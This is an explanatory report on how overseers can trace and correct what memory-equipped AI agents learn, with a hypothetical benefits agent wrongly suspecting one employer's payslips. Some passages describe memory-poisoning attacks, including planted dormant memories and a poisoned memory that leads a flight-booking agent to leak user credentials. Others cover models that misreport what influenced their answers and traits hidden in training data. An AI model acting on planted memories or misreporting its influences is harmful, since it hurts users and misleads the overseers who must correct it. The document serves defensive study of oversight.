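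The supervisor would have learned almost nothing from a single pair of replays. One replay with the lesson and one without it disagree 45% of the time. Most of this apparently large effect is noise, since two replays with the lesson disagree 47% of the time purely by chance, and two without it disagree 42% of the time. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by running each version twice and subtracting the disagreement within versions from the disagreement between them. That is useful when an agent chooses among many actions. For a yes-or-no outcome, comparing the approval rates is simpler and also shows the direction of the effect.

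If the question is about X's staff in general, the office can use fewer replays by running 400 different past claims, each once with the lesson and once without. Suppose removing the lesson changes 10% of the recommendations from hold to approval and 2% from approval to hold. The gap is again 8 points, but the interval is now only 4.7 to 11.3, because most claims get the same recommendation in both runs.

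Removing a note also shortens the prompt and moves the other notes, which can affect the answer by itself. Replacing the note with a neutral one of similar length controls for this. Saleh and colleagues used a similar control when they compared runs in which a secret had been deleted with runs that used a neutral message. The office also has to run replays in a copy of the system, so that the agent doesn't send real letters or store new memories of the test.

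Even a clear result doesn't show which part of the lesson matters. The agent might respond to the word "often", to the employer's name, or to the lesson's position at the top of the prompt. *ReplayLens* tests such explanations by changing one feature of the stored history at a time. In one experiment, two kinds of small memory system made the same decisions as each other, both with their stored history intact and with no history. When the researchers moved complete records to different positions, one kind never changed its decisions, while the other changed between 54% and 80% of them. A supervisor could likewise replace "often" with "rarely" and see whether approvals rise. If they don't, correcting the wording won't help the claimants.

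### When removing one item gives the wrong answer

Removing memories one at a time can fail to reveal the influence of two that contain the same information. Suppose the lesson and the profile of employer X are each enough to lower approvals from 70% to 62%. Removing either one leaves the other in the prompt, so approvals stay at 62% and both appear harmless.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the effect more fairly between entries. The software starts with an empty memory, adds the entries one at a time in a random order, and records the change each one causes, then repeats this for many orders and averages the results. Whichever of the two entries is added first lowers approvals by 8 points, and the other then changes nothing, so each has an average effect of −4 points.

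In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with single removal. They planted wrong memories in long conversations so that an agent gave wrong answers, then tested whether each method could find those memories and restore the right answer.

| What they planted | Found by single removal | Answer restored | Found by Shapley values | Answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong memory | 68.3% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
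| Two memories with the same error | 12.3% | 6.3% | 83.2% | 68.4% |

Some memories do harm only in combination. "Employer X changed its payroll firm in March" and "forged payslips often follow a change of payroll firm" are harmless separately, but together they cast suspicion on everyone at X. Testing each memory alone would show no effect. Removing either one from the full prompt would eliminate the whole effect, so each would look fully responsible. In the 85 cases of this kind, single removal never identified exactly the right pair, while Shapley values led to the right answer 91.8% of the time.

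The drawback is the number of replays needed. Five memories can be combined in 32 ways, so replaying each combination 400 times would take 12,800 replays. With 20 memories there are over a million combinations, so the software has to sample. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 orders. An office that records lineage can test copies of the same claim with fewer replays by removing the lesson and everything derived from it together. This measures their combined influence, although an independent record with the same message could still mask it.

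Average effects can also be too small to detect when a memory matters only in rare cases. Suppose the lesson affects only claims where a payslip has a handwritten correction, about one in 200, and lowers their approval rate from 70% to 10%. The average effect over all claims is 0.3 points, and it would take about 284,000 replays each way to detect that as clearly as the 8-point gap. A random sample of 400 claims would contain about two such cases, and 13% of samples would contain none. If the supervisor suspects that handwritten corrections matter and selects those claims, 20 replays each way are plenty.

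Attackers can plant memories that stay dormant until a sensitive topic comes up or a later session begins, as Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *DriftGuard*. Overseers therefore need test cases that cover unusual situations, especially those where the agent has already gone wrong. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the average benefit of a memory was about six times as large when the agent had just failed at something as when it had not.

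### Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

Prompt attribution gives every part of a prompt a score for its contribution to one answer. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random groups of sentences and measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i s_i$$

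Here $p$ is the probability of the original answer, $s_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in the prompt and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the sentence's score. Some random removals take out both copies of a repeated claim, so the method is less likely than single removal to miss the claim's influence. But the formula adds up separate effects, so it can't properly represent sentences that matter only together. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many online services don't provide.

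In the tests with planted memories, ContextCite identified exactly the right set in 43.5% of cases, the Shapley method in 47.0%, and ProxySPEX, which allows for interactions, in 54.2%. The Shapley method restored the right answer slightly more often than ProxySPEX. All three are good enough to give an overseer a shortlist, which replays can then confirm.

Measures that need no replays are less reliable. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agent booking a flight retrieved a harmless memory that scored high on relevance and on attention, a measure of how heavily the model weighs each part of its prompt. The harmful memory looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address, and only neutralising that memory stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

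### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions apply the idea of removal to training data, but estimate the result without retraining. Let $z$ be a training example, such as one case note, and $z'$ an output the overseer wants to explain. $L$ is the model's loss, the size of its mistake on an example. The score is

$$\mathcal I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

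- $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient for the training example. It lists how the loss on that example would respond to a slight change in each weight.
- $\nabla L(z')$ is the same list for the output.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

The score divided by $n$, the number of training examples, estimates how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if the developer retrained without $z$. A large positive score means that $z$ helped the model produce that output.

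Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. Its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, so training sets $\theta$ to the average, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is then $3-6=-3$, and the curvature is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the number of training examples, 4, gives an estimated change of $-3/4$ if the 6 is removed, which would lower the weight to 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, a change of $-1$, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

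The formula is harder to apply to large models. For 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about 49 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case. Chance differences between training runs can also obscure the effect of one example.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the method against real retraining:

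1. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed the sentences containing it from the training text.
2. They trained one small model on the full text and another on the reduced text.
3. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences must have made the difference.
4. They checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly.

The share of relevant sentences among the ten highest-ranked depended heavily on what the model had learned. With the best approximation, the share was 86% for one grammatical pattern but only 30% for another, which an ordinary keyword search found every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

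The masking problem also appeared with facts. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. On facts that Wikipedia covered well, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could evidently get most of its right answers in other ways.

Studies from 2025 on larger models also had difficulty tracing facts to their source. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues scaled another method to a model with 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens of text, but keyword search was still better at finding passages that state the fact. The texts that most influence an answer may not be the ones that state it, so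 this isn't necessarily an error in the method.

Computing a gradient for an example takes about as much work as training on it once. Scoring a whole pre-training corpus therefore takes computation comparable to a training run, although the developer can store compressed gradients and reuse them. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of about 5 million sentences to limit the computation, and their whole project, including training and failed runs, took 1,730 GPU-hours. A year of case notes is small enough to score in full.

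Overseers should still start with a simple search of the notes for employer X. They could then use influence functions to find notes that never name X but taught the model to distrust a certain kind of payslip. The only way to firmly confirm the suspected notes' influence is to fine-tune again without them and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make about the data. An office that commissions an attribution analysis should therefore agree on the method before anyone sees the results.

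### Asking the model what influenced it

The easiest test is to ask the agent whether the lesson affected its recommendation, but current models answer such questions badly. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models factual questions and a user's suggested answer to each, and told the models to say what they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it but gave the same answer at most once in those four repeats.

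Nine of the models acknowledged a suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had influenced them. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55% of such cases, but they also credited the suggestion in 65% and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect answers score 1, no model scored above 0.66.

Training can make models considerably better at reporting what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the models' own answers, with the closing statement rewritten to match what the replays had shown. The models' scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training has to target the statement that users read. A model that had learned to admit influence in its written reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer. Training only on examples where the influence was a user's suggestion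 made the models worse at reporting other influences, such as retrieved passages, so a developer would need to include examples with stored memories.

The four-replay rule also overstates weak influences. For the woman's claim, it would label about 65% of the holds as caused by the lesson, when the true share is around 21%. A model trained on these labels would learn to make the same error.

Researchers disagree about how useful a model's explanations of its own answers are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) repeats the argument that a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it reached its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations help another model predict what the first will do, and that for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Both can be true, since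 an explanation may describe a model's general tendencies well but leave out what determined a particular decision.

An agent's account is therefore a reasonable source of ideas about what to test. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest checking each of an agent's claims about itself against its logs and code, and marking it supported, contradicted or unresolved. The claim "I did not use the profile of employer X" would stay unresolved until somebody ran the replays.

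### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Overseers can read all of a model's training data and still miss an influence on its behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer the same animal, although the data contained no references to animals. In one case, the share of its answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%.

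In the standard experiment described in *Mechanist* (2026), researchers remove any examples with a possible link to the trait before training the student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher. The shared base model seems to be essential, since Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to pass between different base models. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs on any data moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher overall. The numbers probably carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's weights that affect only a model built the same way.

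It is less clear how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model, and another team found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to fine-tuning with add-on weights (LoRA). The paper also notes that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA explains the GPT results. Developers who fine-tune with LoRA would have reason to worry whether or not the effect also occurs without it.

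For the benefits office, the risk is in training a new model on text that the old agent wrote. Suppose the firm deletes every summary that mentions employer X or forged payslips and fine-tunes on the rest. If the old agent's weights had absorbed the suspicion, the new model might still learn it from unrelated summaries, such as those about parking permits. Nobody has shown this for a suspicion about an employer, but searching the text couldn't rule it out. The firm should record which model wrote each piece of training text, and compare the new model with one trained on similar text from a model that never had the suspicion.

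The effect seems to occur only during training. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a prompt, the trait did not transfer. Reading an agent's external memory is therefore worthwhile, as long as the agent's model doesn't later train on that memory.

### Watching for drift

Drift is a change in behaviour over time that nobody decided on. The simplest way to monitor it is to keep a fixed set of test cases, run them regularly and raise an alarm when the results differ too much from the first ones.

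Suppose the office keeps 400 past claims and gives them to a copy of the agent every week. It knows from many earlier runs that the agent normally approves 70%. If each claim has that chance of approval, the weekly approval rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The table compares two alarm thresholds.

| Alarm if approvals move by | False alarms per year | Chance of noticing a fall to 62% in any one week |
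|---|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 2.6 | 93% |
| 6.9 points | 0.14 (one in seven years) | 68% |

The stricter threshold looks better here, since a lasting fall would probably trigger it within two or three weeks. The office would get more false alarms if it tracked more than one number. With the looser threshold and separate figures for 20 employers, it would get about one false alarm a week, and staff would soon stop investigating.

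A fixed set of test cases reveals only changes that affect those cases. If none of the 400 claims comes from employer X, the lesson could double the holds for X's staff without changing the weekly figure. The office should therefore add cases whenever it finds a new kind of mistake. It should also discard whatever the agent writes during the tests, or the agent will remember the cases.

Saved versions help to find the cause after an alarm. If the office has kept 90 daily snapshots of the memory, it can test the middle one, discard the half of the period that can't contain the change, and repeat. Seven tests will find the day, provided the change happened in one step and each test is large enough to show it. A gradual change can't be traced to a single day, which is part of why Nannini and colleagues find drift legally awkward. The office can also run June's model with March's memory, and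 March's model with June's memory, to see whether the change came from the notes or from the weights. To do this, it has to save the model version, the instructions and the search settings along with the notes.

Published evidence on alarms concerns the narrower problem of spotting a harmful memory before the agent acts on it. Replaying the task once for every retrieved memory would be too slow for live use, so Pan and colleagues ran the replays in advance, three pairs for each memory, and trained a small model to predict the results. When set to flag 10% of harmless memories, the small model caught 48% to 73% of the harmful ones, depending on the test and the agent. The best general-purpose model they tried, Claude Opus 5 with a few examples, caught 33% to 56%.

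At these rates, most alarms would be false when harmful memories are rare. In one of the tests, about 4% of the memories were harmful and the detector caught 55% of them. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, so roughly four alarms in five would be false. If only one memory in 1,000 were harmful, more than 99% of the alarms would be false. The harmful memories were also planted attacks, and a lesson that the system overgeneralised without being attacked may not look like one. The detector could still help overseers choose which memories to test with a full set of replays.

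### What an office can monitor today

| Question | External memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did the material reach the model? | Yes, from the retrieval log | Only whether it was in the training data, if the developer kept a list |
| Did it change this output? | Yes, within a margin of error, by replaying the case without it and its copies | Only by comparison with a model trained without it; influence functions suggest where to look |
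| Has behaviour changed over time? | Yes, on the cases tested, and snapshots can help find the cause | Yes, on the cases tested, but usually only down to a model version or training run |

Tools that read a model's activations can help overseers choose what to test in the weights, but overseers still need evidence from the model's behaviour to tell whether stored material affects what the model does.

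The office can test for the effects of both kinds of storage without access to the model's internals. It takes past claims from X's staff, changes the employer's name and details to those of a similar employer, and compares the agent's recommendations for the two versions. A gap means that the agent treats employer X differently. The office then repeats the test with the external memory switched off. If the gap disappears, the cause was in the notes, and the supervisor can find it by removing groups of them. If the gap remains, the cause is probably in the weights, and the office will need the firm's help to find out which training run put it there.

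## Do people oversee better when they have these tools?

Good memory tools help people know what an agent has stored and whether the agent is using it. There is much less evidence that this knowledge helps them catch a wrong decision about a claimant, a borrower or a patient. In experiments on such decisions, people often followed wrong advice even when they had training, explanations or sources to check.

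### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that overseers can do this only if they have enough power to change what the system does, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. Memory tools mostly help with the first two.

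| Condition | What it means | What a memory tool can add at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system or its effects | An edit that really changes how the agent treats claims |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | A view of the lesson about employer X, its sources and the claims it reached |
| Self-control | The overseer can pay attention, decide and carry out the decision | A little, if it cuts down what the supervisor has to read |
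| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Nothing directly |

Overseers need controls that actually work. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option". A delete button that removes a lesson but leaves it in the agent's weekly summary is similar, and perhaps worse, because the overseer will believe the lesson is gone.

A tool can also weaken one condition while it strengthens another. A page of 2,000 memories gives the supervisor more information, but reading it is tiring and dull. The last condition depends mostly on the job. A supervisor who also has to meet a fraud-detection target has a reason to leave the suspicion about employer X alone, however clearly the software displays it.

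### An experiment with three kinds of memory

The most direct test of memory tools so far comes from software development. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, asked 132 people who had used AI coding tools to build two web applications with an agent, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars. Each project took two sessions, so the agent could carry memories from one session to the next and from the first project to the second. The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 44 with similar experience:

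- **Automatic memory.** The agent wrote and changed its memories by itself. People could read a summary and ask for changes in the chat, but couldn't edit single entries.
- **Static file.** People and the agent shared a text file that both could edit.
- **MemoSync.** The agent proposed memories, and the person accepted, edited or rejected them. Before each task, the software listed the memories the agent planned to use. The agent cited them as it worked, and an audit afterwards marked the ones it had followed or violated.

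After every session, participants saw all the stored items and rated how well each one matched what they wanted the agent to remember, how accurately they thought the agent remembered it, and how far they thought the agent had applied it. A language model checked the finished code to measure the agent's actual use of the items.

| Measure | Automatic memory | Static file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
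| Stored content matched what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy of the person's beliefs about stored content | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Average gap between believed and actual use (ratings from 1 to 5) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Score for the finished applications | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Checks of the memory per person | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Approvals, edits and other control actions per person | under 1 | under 1 | 25.3 |

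The people with the static file could read and change everything in it, but they knew the least about what the agent had stored. They seem to have lost track of the file as it grew. In earlier interviews with 12 developers, Zhang and colleagues had also heard that developers rarely read long memory files in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent was following.

Participants reported about the same workload in all three groups, despite the extra checking. The researchers' tests made a difference of more than half a standard deviation unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The study was also short, taking a median of 131 minutes.

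### Did knowledge or control make the difference?

Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis to investigate why MemoSync had an advantage. This method estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by an intermediate factor. If the design changes the factor by $a$, and each one-unit increase in the factor changes the outcome by $b$, the indirect effect is $a \times b$.

The study compared two factors: how accurately people knew the memory's state, and how fully the finished code carried out what they wanted the agent to remember. The researchers used the second as a measure of control. The outcome was how well stored items matched people's wishes in both content and scope (the sessions or projects where an item applies).

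Better knowledge accounted for 20.2 points of MemoSync's advantage over the static file and 11.0 points of its advantage over automatic memory. The estimated contributions of control were about −1 point and not distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding out that a memory is wrong, and that people can usually get it fixed once they know.

The result is plausible but not firm. Control was close to its maximum in every group, at about 90% or more, so differences in control could explain little. The 95% interval for the comparison with automatic memory barely excluded zero, running from 0.01 to 21.5 points. The questionnaire also displayed only items that were fully stored, so the correct answer to "how accurately does the agent remember this?" was always the top rating. Someone who tends to give top ratings would therefore score well on knowledge and also report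 that the memories matched their wishes, so the two measures would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

MemoSync was not significantly better than automatic memory at getting the scope of memories right. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the two projects were so similar that a memory from one rarely caused harm in the other. This gap is important for overseers because the lesson about employer X caused harm by being applied too widely.

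The study also measured whether the agent stored what people wanted, not whether what it stored was true. A supervisor who shared the suspicion about employer X would report a perfect match even if it were false. Participants were managing their own preferences in a coding task, with no planted false memories to find and no third party who could be harmed. The study compared whole systems, so its results don't show which of MemoSync's features helped. MemoSync users already did better in the first session, before the agent had much to remember, so part of the benefit may have come from reviewing the agent's plans.

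Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while writing a paper, and returned to find that the audit had flagged a rule the agent had not followed. Another stopped the agent as soon as it cited a wrong memory. Six of the nine let the agent work for longer stretches later in the week. This could reflect well-founded trust or the start of carelessness, and a week of logs isn't enough to tell which.

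### How often people catch wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explained it as a problem of limited attention. A person who oversees a reliable system has good reason to focus on other things, and after a long run without trouble may stop checking altogether. The bias has also been found in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of a machine's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

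*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often, so these figures don't apply directly to hospitals.

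Training doesn't remove automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 points lower than the others on diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, or about 28 points lower on each flawed case if the whole loss came from those three. The EU AI Act requires a design that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias, but these doctors scored lower even though their training had given them good reason to be aware of it.

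The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may exist because correct advice helped the other doctors. Another study did measure unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice pushed the study's 223 health professionals well below it.

Some studies give much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted wrong advice to their detriment in only 0.2% of observations.

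These low rates are shares of *all* assessments, including the many where the AI was right, so they are a poor measure of how people behave when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology doctors. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 17 of them. That is 35% of the cases that tested whether the doctor would reject the AI's error, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions.

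The AI still raised these doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Similarly, an office could make better decisions on average while its supervisor misses a third of the agent's mistakes.

### Hiring, lending and the courts

In medicine, researchers usually know the right answer. Hiring and credit decisions are harder to judge because people disagree about what is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that without an agreed correct outcome, it is difficult to show that automation bias distorted an overseer's decision.

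The largest experiment here comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

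The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic. Participants still followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove participants' own bias over nationality, and Germans and Italians each said they preferred applicants from their own country.

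This suggests that showing overseers what a system has learned may not be enough. These overseers could see the biased rule and had the power to ignore it, but they lacked something closer to the fourth condition, fitting intentions. They were paid based on how well the chosen applicant performed, not on fairness, and most of them would have earned more by following either AI. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

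How much people rely on an AI depends a lot on the task, the pay and how good the AI seems. In one hiring experiment, participants chose the applicant the AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time. In another, cited by *BiasLab* (2026), people chose the candidates that a racially biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped making an effort.

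Overriding a model can also do harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who receive a warning whenever a model is unsure about an applicant. If the model would have granted the loan and the lender refuses it out of prejudice, the applicant is worse off than with no human involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits. The book also describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them.

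### Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing

The study by Chanda and colleagues gives reason for caution about showing supervisors where a lesson came from. Their AI listed its sources, and the doctors judged whether at least one source supported its answer.

| Situation | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
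| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been quicker to see support for it. Even so, the difference is large enough to take seriously.

The lesson about employer X would look well supported when displayed. Under "payslips from employer X are often forged", the supervisor would find three real case files, each with a caseworker's note about a forgery. But the lesson is misleading because it ignores the 397 other payslips, which nobody listed as sources. A display for overseers should therefore include the evidence the agent did not use, or at least a count of it.

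Explanations have a similar weakness. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not prevent this. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Suspicions stored in a model's weights should therefore be harder to challenge than those in written notes, because the supervisor has to rely on a specialist's account of them.

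### Does a duty of oversight shift the blame?

Some critics think a legal duty of oversight can do more harm than good. Sterz and colleagues cite Green, who reviewed 41 policy documents and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight such policies require. On this view, the human's presence mainly makes a faulty system look acceptable. Organisations also often adopt AI because they think people decide badly, and then rely on the same people to catch its mistakes.

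Elish, whom Zhang and colleagues cite, uses "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a machine they barely controlled, much like Fink's "liability sponge". Memory tools could make this worse. Suppose the agent asks the supervisor to approve each new memory, and the lesson about employer X is the fortieth of sixty on a Friday afternoon. The supervisor may approve it without reading it carefully, and the log will still name them as the person who approved it.

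Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are morally responsible only if they have power, knowledge and self-control. A supervisor who has ten minutes to handle sixty approvals doesn't have them, so the responsibility falls at least partly on whoever designed the job. They caution that this is a moral account, not a legal one. They also think organisations can improve the role by training overseers on the system's actual errors, keeping oversight separate from conflicting duties, and having people form their own view of a case before they see the AI's.

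The evidence for these measures is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed planted errors, although their course was general and did not have them practise on one system's typical mistakes. Forming a view first seems to reduce the influence of the AI's answer, but people like systems that require this less. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also formed a view first, and they still gave up 17 correct answers. Accountability can also backfire. If the supervisor must write a report to release a claim but not to leave it on hold, more claims will stay on hold.

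Green's point seems right where nobody has measured how well overseers do, which is probably most places, but it doesn't show that oversight can't work. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the hiring and lending experiment that individual oversight is not sufficient, and that decision-makers need guidelines and data on their own performance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework whose first step is to write down the task, its risks and its intended outcomes. For a hiring system, it names the risk that the AI rates applicants below their real suitability, which at least tells overseers what to look for.

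### Too many memories to read

Reading 2,000 memories at 20 seconds each takes about 11 hours, and the agent will have written more by the time the supervisor finishes. Approving each memory as it arrives spreads the work out but doesn't reduce it. Even the developers who liked MemoSync asked for fewer confirmations after a week.

Users can instead set rules in advance for what an AI remembers. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 cases in which people had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted them into 15 categories. Their software, FENCE, lets a user choose categories once, then keeps anything said on those subjects out of the AI's lasting memory unless the user makes an exception. Fifteen people who tried it found it easier to understand and trust than deleting memories afterwards.

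The benefits office could use a rule like this to block general lessons about employers, but only if someone thought of that category beforehand. The opinions of 15 people also don't show how often the filter fails.

### When an AI chooses what people see

The other proposal is to let an AI pick out the memories or decisions that need attention. Sterz and colleagues suggest something similar for hiring, where a tool could set aside the evaluations that are obviously fair and leave the rest for a person to review.

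A randomised trial gives some support to the idea that such tools improve oversight. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 doctors trained in AI use assess six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, which showed the average rating from three language models of different families. The doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

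However, the test may overstate how well the method works. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When a language model makes an error on its own, the rating models may accept it because they learned from much the same text, and the light would then be green for the errors that doctors most need to notice.

MemoSync is more exposed to this problem because the agent's own model proposes the memories, selects them for each task and carries out the audit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's selection affects what people see, and that people who rely on an automated aid tend to miss whatever it doesn't flag. They suggest the software also show which memories it left out and why, and record whether the agent or the person made each decision.

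That helps only if somebody looks at what the AI left out. Suppose 40 of the agent's 2,000 memories are wrong, and the AI picks 100 for review, including 30 of the wrong ones. The supervisor corrects all 30 and will probably be impressed, since almost a third of the list needed fixing. The other ten mistakes are among 1,900 entries that nobody reads. If the supervisor also reads 100 of those at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

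$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{1900}\right)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

For a 95% chance, the sample would need about 490 entries, or nearly three hours of reading.

Planting mistakes takes less work. The office could add 20 false memories to a copy of the store and see how many the AI picks out. If it finds all 20, the office can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of mistakes like the planted ones. The agent's real mistakes may be subtler, as the traffic-light trial suggests, so someone still needs to read a random sample of entries. That reader should work from the original case files and not know which entries the AI flagged. Otherwise, the reader will be inclined to accept the AI's judgment that the unflagged entries are correct.

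## What should an organisation put in place for a system that keeps learning?

An organisation needs to have a person check each new lesson before the system uses it on live cases, and to keep the records and saved versions required to undo it later. Where mistakes are hard to reverse, as in decisions about benefits, the safest workable arrangement is probably to let the agent propose lessons during use but apply them only in reviewed releases.

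### The life of one lesson

Suppose the benefits office had such a process in March, when the agent read the three case files about forged payslips from employer X.

| Step | What happens to the lesson | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The agent drafts "payslips from employer X are often forged", and the software saves the draft with its sources, date and model version | Agent and software |
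| Quarantine | The draft waits in a store that the agent can't search, so no summary or profile can repeat it | Software |
| Review | A reviewer opens the three files, counts X's other payslips and changes the text to "three forged payslips in March, out of 400 checked" | A caseworker who didn't handle the three claims |
| Release | The supervisor compares the agent's recommendations on past claims with and without the lesson, then approves it until 30 June | Supervisor |
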